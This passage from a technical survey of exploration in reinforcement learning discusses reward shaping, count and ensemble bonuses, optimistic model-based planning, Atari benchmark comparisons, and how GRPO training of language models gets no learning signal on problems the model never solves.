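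Laidlaw and colleagues tested pre-trained policies on 82 BRIDGE tasks. They trained the Atari policies to imitate recordings of human play, and the Procgen policies with PPO for 25 million steps on 500 levels that are not in BRIDGE. During pre-training, they rewarded the policies for some randomness so that few actions would end up with a probability near zero.

They then used each policy as the starting point for PPO and recalculated the effective horizon with that policy in place of random play. The recalculated horizon accurately predicted the change in the number of steps PPO needed. Predictions from covering length were very inaccurate, and the other bounds they compared don't depend on the starting policy. This supports the idea that a pre-trained policy helps by making informative outcomes more likely. But PPO draws its actions from the policy's probabilities, so the experiment can't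 show how well epsilon-greedy would use the same starting point.

In two-player games, self-play can provide frequent rewards without demonstrations. An agent that plays against a copy of itself wins half of its games on average if there are no draws, however badly it plays. Against an expert, a beginner might have to make dozens of good moves in a row before its first win. However, two beginners playing each other may never reach the positions that matter against a stronger player.

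### The puzzle of reward shaping

Potential-based reward shaping, the standard way to add intermediate rewards, uses a function Φ that gives each state a score, such as minus the distance to the goal. After each step, the agent receives

$$r+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

instead of r. The added terms cancel along the way, so without discounting they change an episode's total only by Φ at the last state minus Φ at the first. If Φ is 0 at both, every policy keeps its original total, and with it the same myopic exploration gap. Yet practitioners often find that shaping speeds up learning.

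Dann and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the agent's initial estimates. Their example is a branching tree, but the lock without costs works in much the same way. Let Φ be 1 in every state after the first correct press, and 0 at the start and after the episode ends.

| Press | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first press | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong first press | 0 | 0 |
| Correct press in between | 0 | 0 |
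| Wrong press after the first | 0 | −1 |
| Last correct press | 1 | 0 |

Opening the lock still gives a total of 1, and failing still gives 0. With zero initial estimates, the agent soon finds the correct first press. From then on, each wrong button gives −1 the first time the agent presses it, so its estimate falls below the correct button's estimate of zero. Except when it explores at random, the agent presses each of these wrong buttons at most once.

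If the estimates start at −1 instead, a wrong press gives what the agent expected. A correct press leads to a state whose estimate is also −1, so both buttons keep the same value. The agent has to guess all the later presses in one episode, which takes more than half a million episodes on average. The shaped rewards and ε are the same in both cases, so only the initial estimates can explain the difference.

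For Q-learning with a table, a short calculation shows that this is the whole effect. Suppose one agent learns from the original rewards with estimates Q(s,a), and another learns from shaped rewards with estimates Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Without discounting, the correction in the second agent's update is

$$r+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a')-\Phi(s')\right]-\left[Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)\right]$$

$$=\;r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

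which is the first agent's correction. Subtracting Φ(s) lowers all the estimates in a state equally, so both agents also have the same greedy action and behave identically. Shaping the rewards is therefore equivalent to adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates. A high potential in unexplored states makes the agent optimistic about them.

### Shaping on 77 mazes

Laidlaw and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion, because the effective horizon partly predicted the effects of shaping. They made 77 shaped versions of the 33 MiniGrid mazes, using three potentials: minus the distance to the goal ignoring obstacles, the number of open doors, and the number of objects the agent has picked up. They compared the predicted and actual changes in how many steps PPO and DQN needed.

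| Prediction based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.4-fold | 12-fold |
| Planning window | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.1-fold | 12-fold |
| Bounds that ignore rewards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold |

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon does well for both algorithms. But for DQN, which uses epsilon-greedy, the planning window better predicted which mazes would benefit most from shaping. Both measures also gave very inaccurate estimates of the size of the effect. The bounds in the last row always predict no change, so their typical error equals the typical actual change, which was only 1.3-fold for PPO and 1.9-fold for DQN. The comparison included only mazes that an algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so it missed cases where shaping made the difference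 between success and failure.

Shaping does not reduce the noise in the value estimates used to define the effective horizon, so noise reduction can't reconcile the two papers on that measure. GORP, the algorithm that defines the effective horizon, compares the total rewards of whole random episodes from the same state s. If Φ is 0 at the end of each episode, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every total. In a state of the lock with a potential of 0.5, for example, failure gives −0.5 instead of 0 and success gives 0.5 instead of 1. The gap between them and the amount of noise stay the same, so GORP needs exactly as many episodes as before.

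A more likely explanation is that shaping changed the total rewards in the 77 mazes. Laidlaw and colleagues describe adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step, with no correction when an episode ends. An agent that opens a door and then runs out of time would keep the reward for the door. On the lock, if each correct press raised the potential by 1/20 and there were no correction at the end, the agent would keep the reward for every correct press, and the effective horizon would fall from about 19 to 1. The myopic exploration gap would change too, so this would not contradict Dann and colleagues.

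Discounting also changed the totals for PPO and DQN, which used γ = 0.99 on the mazes, but the shaping terms had no discount. An agent that opens a door at step 10 and closes it at step 20 gains 0.99¹⁰ and loses 0.99²⁰, for a net discounted reward of about 0.09.

Shaping with a good potential could still help PPO by making its early updates less noisy. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of each state's value from the rewards that follow, so that its updates depend less on luck. By the same algebra as for Q-learning, shaping is like starting that estimate at Φ. That starting point would not by itself lead the agent to new states. Repeating the experiment with Φ set to 0 at the end of every episode, and with matching discounts, would show how much of the benefit remains.

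### Learning about states the agent has not visited

An agent that stores its values in a table learns about each state-action pair only by visiting it. Grouping similar states lets one visit update all of them. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues point out that this grouping usually takes expert knowledge and has mostly worked on small problems. They see frame-skipping as an easy substitute, which assumes that states close together in time usually need the same action. A neural network has to learn which states are similar.

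Suppose a light on the lock shows red or green, and its colour always determines the correct button. Every correct press earns a reward of 1/20. With ε = 0.1 and zero initial estimates, an agent that stores separate estimates for each state opens the lock after about 35 episodes on average, because it has to find the correct button in each one. An agent that stores one pair of estimates per colour needs about five. Once it has made one correct press under each light, it has the right greedy action in all twenty states, including those it has never reached. Similar sharing across states probably explains why DQN learned Pong so quickly.

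This doesn't help if only the last press earns a reward and all the estimates start at zero. The shared estimates stay at zero until the first success, so every press is still a coin toss and opening the lock still takes about a million episodes.

Even then, a network's random initial weights can help, because they break ties the same way for every state with the same light. If all four combinations of greedy actions are equally likely, one network in four starts with the correct button for each colour. With ε = 0.1, such a network has a 36% chance of opening the lock on its first attempt if its weights barely change during the episode.

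Generalisation can also lead the agent to dismiss a state-action pair it has never tried. In the earlier four-state task, the agent estimated the value of going on at 3, 2 and 1 in the first three states, and had never gone on in the fourth. If the designer replaces the table with a straight line through these three values, the line predicts 0 for the missing pair, whose true value is 10. A network that learned the same pattern would make the same mistake, and its prediction would appear to be supported by data.

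Worse, the mistake reinforces itself. The estimates of 3, 2 and 1 are this low only because the agent undervalues going on in the fourth state. If it started with an estimate of 10 for that pair, value iteration would also give 10 for going on in the other three states, and a line through those values would again predict 10 for the fourth. Both lines fit the agent's data perfectly, so the agent can find out which is right only by trying to go on in the fourth state.

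It is hard to measure how much deep reinforcement learning owes to generalisation, but a comparison by Laidlaw and colleagues suggests that some games require little of it. They ran GORP, which learns only a fixed list of actions, on seven Atari games that could last up to 30 minutes. The versions they used were deterministic, so a memorised sequence was enough. GORP beat both PPO and DQN on two of the games, and at least one of them on three more.

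### Training on many tasks at once

A policy for one task can take the agent most of the way to the reward in another. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks*, prove that epsilon-greedy can be efficient if the agent learns a sufficiently varied set of tasks together.

The algorithm learns a separate policy for each task. To collect an episode for one task, it picks a task at random, possibly the same one, and follows that task's policy with epsilon-greedy exploration until the episode ends. It adds the episode to the data for the task it was collected in, then refits the policies and repeats.

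They illustrate this with a hallway. If the only goal is N steps away, epsilon-greedy can take exponentially long to find it. Now suppose there are N tasks, with goals at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on up to N. Once the agent has learned to reach the goal at distance i − 1, it can follow that policy and needs only one exploratory step to reach the next goal. Xu and colleagues lower ε during each episode, using ε_h = 1/(h + 1) at step h, and calculate the chance of reaching goal i this way as

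$$\left(\prod_{h=1}^{i-1}(1-\varepsilon_h)\right)\varepsilon_i=\frac{1}{i}\cdot\frac{1}{i+1}.$$

For the twentieth goal, this is one in 420. The agent also has to pick the right policy out of twenty, which makes it one in 8,400.

This calculation also gives a rough estimate of the total number of episodes. If the agent has to solve the tasks strictly in order, it needs about 1.2 million episodes for all twenty, slightly more than the million that random play needs to open a single twenty-step lock. The agent gains an advantage as the distance grows, needing about 37 million episodes for forty tasks, while random play would need about a trillion to open a forty-step lock.

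Their general result extends the myopic exploration gap to a set of tasks. For a single task with a rare reward, the gap can be as small as 2^(−H/2). For a sufficiently varied set of M tasks with a table of states, it is at least of order 1/√(AMH). This variety is demanding, because the tasks must share the same transitions and include one that rewards reaching each state at each step, or S × H tasks in all. If the transitions and rewards are weighted sums of d known features, one task per feature and step is enough. Xu and colleagues describe their result as turning the design of an exploration strategy into the design of a set of tasks, but the designer still has to provide a task for every place the agent might need to learn about.

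When each task is to reach a particular state, the agent can generate many of these lessons from its own failures. Hindsight experience replay, a common technique, relabels an episode as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. An attempt at the lock that fails after seven correct presses becomes a successful example of reaching the seventh state. Xu and colleagues argue that this technique is equivalent to their algorithm, which would help explain why simple exploration works in robotics tasks with many possible goals.

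They also tested how much task choice matters, using a simulated two-legged robot that walks over stumps. They trained it with PPO on stumps from one of three height ranges, then counted how many of 121 test courses it mastered and averaged the count over ten runs.

| Stump height in training | Courses mastered |
|---|---|
| 0.0–0.3 | 28.1 |
| 1.3–1.6 | 41.6 |
| 2.6–3.0 | 11.5 |

Medium stumps worked best, and an established algorithm that chooses training tasks automatically also favoured medium heights. Xu and colleagues had predicted this because policies trained on such courses had more varied internal features. But all three ranges are about equally narrow, so the experiment doesn't compare training on many heights with training on few. Medium stumps may be hard enough to teach useful skills and easy enough to learn from. The experiment therefore supports choosing tasks of moderate difficulty.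 The evidence that diverse tasks make epsilon-greedy work comes mainly from the proof.

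## Does optimism beat epsilon-greedy when neural networks are used?

The guarantees for optimistic algorithms assume that the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state. These counts are nearly useless in a video game played from the screen, because a moving enemy or a new score changes the screen, and the agent may never see the same one twice. Almost every count is then zero, so a bonus based on the counts is the same almost everywhere. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, Stadie (2015) says that researchers often fell back on epsilon-greedy in complex tasks because the algorithms with guarantees had to list every state-action pair.

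### Replacing the visit count

A pseudo-count estimates how often the agent has seen something similar to the current screen. The agent trains a density model, which gives each screen a probability, on all the screens it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen now, and ρ′ its probability after the model trains on that screen once more. If the model simply counted, ρ would be N/n for a screen seen N times out of n, and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

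$$\hat N(s)=\frac{\rho(s)\,(1-\rho'(s))}{\rho'(s)-\rho(s)}.$$

If seeing a screen raises its estimated probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count N̂ is about 1.9, even if the agent had never seen that exact screen before. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. The agent adds a bonus of β/√N̂ to its reward, where β sets the bonus's size. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) compared this with a bonus proportional to 1/N̂, which did worse, possibly because it shrinks too quickly.

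Random network distillation (RND) doesn't need a density model. It uses a neural network f with random weights that never change, and trains a second network f̂ to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error,

$$r_{\text{bonus}}(s)=\lVert \hat f(s)-f(s)\rVert^2,$$

which is small for states similar to those in the training data and usually large for the rest. Other methods, including Stadie's, reward the agent for reaching states where its learned model of the game predicts badly.

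An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much its networks disagree. Suppose five networks estimate the value of an action at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, while they all put a second action at 0.65. The first action has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An agent that uses the mean plus one standard deviation as an upper confidence bound values the first action at 0.7 and takes it. Bootstrapped DQN, a 2016 method, instead trains each network on its own random selection of the data, then picks one network at random and follows it for a whole episode, so it would take the first action in one episode out of five. Bootstrapped DQN is a neural version of RLSVI, the method that keeps one set of randomised values per episode.

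If the agent has never found a reward, all five networks can learn to predict zero everywhere and so stop disagreeing too early. Later versions therefore add a fixed random function to each network, and training cancels it out only where there is data. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found that this often fails too. In a simple curve-fitting test, the usual random functions were close to straight lines, so networks that agreed on two clusters of data also agreed in the gap between them.

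The random function also disturbs the value estimates. If g is the random function, training the rest of the network by ordinary Q-value updates is equivalent to replacing the reward r with

$$r+\gamma g(s',a')-g(s,a).$$

This has the same form as potential-based shaping with a random potential. In a table of values the extra terms would cancel exactly, but a network has to fit them, and its fitting errors spread through its updates. Diaz-Bone and colleagues built DEVOTE, an agent that trains separate networks for the reward and the uncertainty so that the two don't mix.

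### Networks that start out pessimistic

With a table of values, high initial estimates were enough to solve the twenty-step lock. Deep reinforcement learning usually begins with estimates close to zero, which is the lowest possible value when no reward is negative. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, point out that raising a network's initial outputs is easy, but the effect doesn't last. They set ten networks to output 3 everywhere and trained them on a few points. Away from those points, the networks ended up with very different values, many no longer high.

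A reward bonus doesn't fix this, because the agent receives it only after trying an action. Suppose an agent has two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1, and its estimates for both start at zero. If it tries the worse action first, that estimate rises above zero and the greedy agent repeats the action forever. Adding a bonus to the reward raises the estimate further, so the agent is even less likely to switch.

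The method of Rashid and colleagues, OPIQ, adds optimism to the network's output:

$$Q^{+}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^M}.$$

N is the visit count or a pseudo-count, C sets the size of the optimism, and M controls how fast it fades. With C = 1 and M = 2, the untried action in the example has a value of 1. The worse action's value falls to about 0.35 after one try (0.1 plus 1/4, ignoring the reward bonus), so the agent tries the better one next.

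The complete update trains the network to bring Q(s_t, a_t) closer to the target

$$y=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i\,(r_{t+i}+b_{t+i})+\gamma^n\,\max_{a}\,Q^{+}_{\text{old}}(s_{t+n},a).$$

The sum contains the next n rewards, each with a bonus b = β/√N, where N is the count for the state-action pair that produced the reward. Q⁺_old is Q⁺ computed with an older copy of the network, as in DQN. The optimistic term in Q⁺_old makes states with untried actions valuable, and later updates carry that value back to the states leading there. Rashid and colleagues allow the C in this term to differ from the one used to choose actions.

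A tabular version of this algorithm that starts from zero estimates keeps the √(H⁴SAT) regret bound of optimistic Q-learning when M is at least 1. Removing either the optimism in action selection or the reward bonus can make its regret grow linearly with time, even on simple tasks. The neural version outperformed DQN agents that used only a pseudo-count bonus on tasks with rare rewards. It still took occasional epsilon-greedy actions, so in practice the two ideas are often combined.

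### Optimistic planning with a learned model

An agent that learns a model of its environment can be optimistic about the model instead of the Q-values, as UCRL2 is. For a robot, finding the most favourable plausible model requires searching over policies and complicated functions at once, and nobody knows how to do that exactly with a reasonable amount of computation.

H-UCRL, published in 2020, approximates the search by giving the planner imaginary controls, one for each variable that describes the state. At each step the planner chooses a real action and uses the imaginary controls to set where the next state lands within the model's margin of error. A standard simulated humanoid has 21 real controls and 67 state variables, so the planner would have to choose 88 numbers at every step.

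Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, removed the imaginary controls. Their agent plans with its average model and maximises

$$\text{expected sum of } \big(r(s,a)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s,a)\rVert\big),$$

where σ(s,a) is the model's uncertainty about the next state. The justification is a version of the simulation lemma: the model misjudges a policy only through the errors that policy runs into, so a large enough reward for uncertainty covers the difference. With suitable assumptions about how smooth the environment is, the total becomes an upper estimate of the policy's true value, and regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

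The simplification makes the regret bound slightly worse than the best one for optimistic planning, but on two small control tasks SOMBRL did better than H-UCRL and took about a third of the computing time. The theory gives a value for λ, but Sukhija and colleagues tune it instead. In most experiments they did this automatically, using a method from *MaxInfoRL* (2024), which adds a similar reward for information to agents that learn without planning.

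### Where directed exploration wins

Optimism has its clearest advantage on Deep Sea, the grid where a single move to the left makes the treasure unreachable for the rest of the episode. bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks released in 2019, includes Deep Sea in sizes from 10 to 50 to show how an agent's learning time grows with the size of the grid. An agent that moves at random for 10,000 episodes will almost certainly reach the far corner of a 10 × 10 grid at least once. Its chance falls to 46% at size 14 and below 1% at size 20.

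Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran several agents without reward on the size-50 grid for 500,000 steps (10,000 episodes) and measured how much of the grid they visited. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard agent that draws random actions from its policy, covered little. RND and an adapted version of SOMBRL covered more, and DEVOTE matched the best of them. An ensemble that followed one randomly chosen member per episode, much like bootstrapped DQN, provided little benefit.

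Deep Sea may make these methods look better than they are. The agent receives its position as a list of zeros with a single one, so every cell looks equally different from every other. Diaz-Bone and colleagues note that almost any random function can then detect new cells. Measuring novelty is harder when states resemble each other. In a spiral maze, the ensemble did well and RND failed. On a simulated running robot, RND beat SAC, but the ensemble helped little. DEVOTE beat all of them on both tasks.

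Penalties for large actions hinder greedy planning in the same way as the small penalties in the twenty-step lock. Sukhija and colleagues added such a penalty to two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and spinning an object with a finger. Dreamer, which trains its policy inside a learned model, failed both tasks, but the same agent earned much higher returns when the reward for uncertainty was added. Earlier work on H-UCRL had found that greedy planners settle on small, safe actions when large ones are penalized.

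Another test used a remote-controlled car that had to drift into a parking space. In simulation, optimism made little difference when rewards were frequent, but the greedy agent got worse as they became rarer. On the real car with a sparse reward, the greedy agent learned the manoeuvre in one of five attempts and otherwise stayed where it started. The optimistic agent learned it within 20 trials. Most of the ordinary image-based tasks had no such trap, and the two versions of Dreamer performed about equally well on them.

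The baselines in these experiments explore by adding randomness to each action, but they are not epsilon-greedy agents. In Venture, an Atari game with rare rewards, Dreamer scored only when it had the uncertainty reward. But an agent can score in Venture without optimism. In another experiment, an epsilon-greedy agent called Rainbow averaged about 1,600 points when given 200 million frames.

Agent57 (2020) is the best-known success for directed exploration on Atari. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it was the first deep reinforcement learning program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. It trained a range of policies, from very exploratory to very greedy, and a controller learned which ones to use. Because so many parts of the agent were new, the result can't show how much exploration contributed.

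### Sixty Atari games

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compares exploration methods using the same learner for each, a comparison that Agent57 can't provide. The learner is an implementation of Rainbow, a version of DQN with several improvements. The games had sticky actions, and each method had five runs of 200 million frames. The epsilon-greedy baseline lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames. The bonus agents used the same schedule and added a bonus to the reward, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a bonus to epsilon-greedy.

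They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was common practice, and then tested them on the other games. The table shows average scores on the seven games that researchers had classified as the hardest to explore. The pseudo-counts come from a density model called CTS.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
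| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Pitfall | −5.3 | −6.5 | −1.8 | −15.7 |

The bonuses raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge more than sixfold but gave no clear improvement on the other six games. Researchers had classed those games as hard because DQN failed at them, but Rainbow, the baseline here, learned several of them with epsilon-greedy exploration. Across all 60 games in the study, RND scored higher than plain epsilon-greedy on 25, lower on 34 and the same on one. Many of these differences are small enough to be noise, but the results show no sign of a general benefit.

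Ali Taïga and colleagues then tested whether poor tuning or too little training explained the bonuses' weak results. Retuning RND and pseudo-counts on five easier games helped mainly on those five. They also extended training to a billion frames on the hard games and a few easier ones. The extra training didn't help the bonuses on the hard games, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

Noisy networks did better than epsilon-greedy on 44 of the 60 games. They add random noise to the network's weights and learn how large the noise on each weight should be. Unlike a fixed rate of random actions, the noise can shrink where it hurts performance, but the method isn't optimistic, because nothing directs the agent to what it hasn't seen.

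The 2016 pseudo-count paper reported a more favourable result, with its bonus beating no bonus across 60 Atari games after 200 million frames. That paper used a weaker learner, A3C, which may account for the difference. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow already provides some of the benefit of a bonus. Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without reaching it many times. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the epsilon-greedy agent seldom gets far enough to have such an experience.

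### What strong agents use now

Recent agents have mostly abandoned plain epsilon-greedy, but few rely on optimism. Dreamer samples its actions from a stochastic policy and gets a small reward for keeping it random. Sukhija and colleagues report that simple methods like this still dominate real applications, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues write that practical algorithms mostly add noise to each action independently.

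Wayfarer, one of the strongest Atari agents of 2026, explores with learned skills. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained it on ten games chosen because progress on them had been slow. Wayfarer learns features that change slowly as it plays, such as which part of a building it is in. For each feature, it trains one skill that increases the feature and another that decreases it. It chooses among single actions and whole skills according to their estimated values, and noisy networks add some randomness.

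A skill can take the agent distances that random actions would almost never cover. In Private Eye, reaching a gun that the player needs takes about 600 correct decisions, and one of Wayfarer's skills reached it after 6% of training. The agent had learned that skill without any reward from the game, only from moving along its slowest feature. Temporally extended epsilon-greedy gets farther by repeating one button, whereas these skills can turn corners and climb ladders.

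After 200 million frames, Wayfarer's median score on the ten games was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. It beat Rainbow and another established agent, which also learn from a single stream of play, and matched Dreamer, which plays several copies of a game at once. It led these agents on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye but, like them, never got a positive score in Pitfall.

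Lintunen and Machado also ran shorter tests with parts of the agent removed or changed. The median score was 2.5 times as high with skills as without them. Replacing the noisy networks with an epsilon-greedy schedule lowered overall results, perhaps because a random draw could commit the agent to a long skill at the wrong time. A version that used skills only for epsilon-greedy exploration, without learning their values, stayed competitive on the games that were hardest to explore but did worse overall. The skills therefore helped the agent learn from what it found as well as explore.

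Comparisons between such agents need care because features other than the exploration rule can help. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that softmax policies and parallel copies of the game can improve exploration. Its own agent uses one copy of the game, so it limited RND to one copy to make the comparison fair.

### Novelty that doesn't matter

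An agent with a novelty bonus may spend its time on things that are new but useless. The standard example is a television showing random noise, which always produces new images. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a small version, in which an agent can inspect an alarm or keep a changing display switched on. Inspecting the alarm gives the agent evidence about the world but only a few new observations, while the display shows several different symbols that teach it nothing.

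A count bonus favours the display. If the agent gets 1/√n for the nth sighting of a symbol, seeing the same symbol for T steps earns about 2√T. Spreading the T steps evenly over four symbols earns about 4 × 2√(T/4) = 4√T, which over 10,000 steps is about 400 instead of 200. The agent collects this bonus even after it has learned everything it can about the display.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an exploration bonus should respond to the agent's lack of knowledge, ignore randomness in the environment, and fade to zero once the agent understands what happens. One approach is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of their errors, since predictions of pure noise don't keep improving. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested such a bonus on six Atari games, adding buttons that replaced the screen with a random photograph.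 The bonus did best on four of the games. With the photographs available, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man.

Irrelevant details also multiply the states that an optimistic agent has to investigate. Suppose ten lamps next to the twenty-step lock flicker on and off. They have 1,024 possible patterns, so an agent that treats each pattern as a different state has 40,960 state-action pairs to try instead of 40. Wayfarer is designed to avoid this by learning its slow features from what its actions affect. This is meant to exclude features such as a timer, which changes slowly but which no skill can speed up.

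Even a bonus for relevant novelty can arrive too late. One network has to learn the bonus, and a later one has to learn where the bonus leads, while the agent keeps collecting data. In *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues found that when data is scarce, the usual bonus methods are biased, cover the environment slowly and can do harm. They instead train separate policies for exploring and for earning reward, much as E3 computes two plans. DEVOTE also uses separate policies.

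### Tasks that stay exponential for every method

Some tasks take exponentially long however cleverly the agent explores. Suppose the twenty-step lock took all twenty presses before opening or staying shut, instead of ending the attempt at the first wrong press. A failed attempt would then rule out only one combination, so an agent could do no better than try the 1,048,576 combinations one by one. If all are equally likely, it would need about 524,000 attempts on average, half as many as random play. Adding ten steps would multiply that number by about a thousand.

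This is consistent with the bounds for optimism, which are polynomial in the number of states. Here the outcome depends on every press so far, so the state has to include all of them, which makes about a million states. The original lock is easy for an optimistic agent only because it reveals each mistake immediately, which lets the agent learn one button at a time.

A neural network helps in a large task if what it learns about some states also applies to others. In this lock, nothing the agent learns about one combination helps it with the others. Better exploration can't make up for that, but a hint or a reward for partial progress can.

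### Agents that fail to learn from their best episodes

Exploration only provides data, and a network may fail to learn from it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this by comparing an agent's average score with the best 5% of the episodes it had generated. A large gap suggests that the agent found good behaviour but didn't learn to repeat it. To combine different games, Berseth divided this gap by the distance between the best episodes and the agent's initial performance:

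$$\text{gap}=\frac{V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{learned}}}{V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{initial}}}.$$

On five Atari games chosen to represent the full set, the gap was about 0.68 for DQN and PPO, meaning the agents kept only about a third of the improvement shown in their best episodes. The result was similar when Berseth used only recent episodes, so old episodes alone don't explain the gap. On an easy simulated running task, the gap was small.

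Adding an RND bonus raised the agents' scores and widened the gap, since the agents found better episodes but learned a smaller share of what those episodes contained. A larger network also widened the gap in the Atari games tested. Berseth concludes that learning from experience is often a bigger obstacle than exploration, which could help explain why bonuses did so little for Rainbow.

Luck accounts for some of the gap. Suppose an agent already plays perfectly, but its scores vary randomly along a bell curve with a standard deviation of half their average. Its best 5% of episodes would then average about twice its average score, though it has nothing left to learn from them. Berseth therefore also used deterministic games, where an agent can repeat its best episode exactly by replaying the same actions. The learned policies still scored lower than that episode.

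Epsilon-greedy itself causes part of the shortfall. In simplified versions of Breakout and Space Invaders, DQN's random actions repeatedly took it off good paths. DQN performed much better when Berseth turned these actions off, and in Breakout it came close to the average of its best 5%.

The measure also can't detect a complete failure to explore. An agent that never opens the twenty-step lock has a best and average score of 0, so it has no gap. Pitfall would look equally unproblematic, though no agent in Lintunen and Machado's comparison got a positive score there. The measure is more informative in Montezuma's Revenge, where Berseth's agent had many good episodes but its average stayed near zero. The agent had explored well enough to find the early rewards but hadn't learned to collect them reliably.

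An optimistic agent can also stop exploring if its network learns poorly. It has to keep changing its goal, because a place stops being interesting once the agent has visited it. Diaz-Bone and colleagues observed that more and more of the network's units became inactive during training in a U-shaped maze, until the policy could no longer adapt and the agent stopped reaching new places. When they regularly moved the exploration networks' weights part of the way back towards random values, the units stayed active and the agent kept exploring.

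## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

It does. A language model that never samples a correct answer to a problem gets no reward to learn from, like an agent that never opens the lock. But the model learns from a large amount of text before this training starts, so it samples correct answers far more often than random choice would.

### Text as a Markov decision process

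*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) treats writing an answer as an MDP. Each action is a token, which is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. Each action adds one token to the state, so the transitions are deterministic. The policy is the language model, which gives every possible next token a probability. An episode is one complete answer.

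In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the finished answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The task therefore resembles the lock that takes all twenty presses before it either opens or stays shut. Choosing tokens uniformly at random would be hopeless, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular five-token answer is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶.

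A language model trained by reinforcement learning explores by sampling from its own probabilities, which is softmax exploration. Nothing directs it towards answers it is uncertain about. But because each token depends on the text before it, the model can follow through on an approach, which dithering in games often fails to do. For example, a model that happens to start a proof by induction will usually continue with it.

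### When every sampled answer fails

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. If only one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong answer's is −0.26.

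If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore provide no learning signal. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.001, all 16 answers are wrong with probability 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4%.

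| Chance of solving the problem | Groups of 16 with a signal | Groups of 512 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 99.4% |

At a success rate of 0.001, a model needs an average of about 63 groups of 16 samples to find one correct answer. At one in a million, it needs 62,500 groups. Larger groups don't reduce the number of samples needed. At the 0.001 rate, 512 samples have a 40% chance of including a correct answer whether they form one group or 32.

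### How training narrows what the model samples

Training can also make rare correct answers rarer. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 90% of the time and by method B 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Every correct answer gets the same advantage, but A produces 90 times as many correct answers as B. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) notes that the total credit a method receives is proportional to how often the model samples it. If the policy has one adjustable score per method, an average update raises A's score 90 times as much as B's. The probabilities must add up to 1, so B becomes less likely even though all its answers are correct. Unlike epsilon-greedy, GRPO sets no minimum probability for any action.

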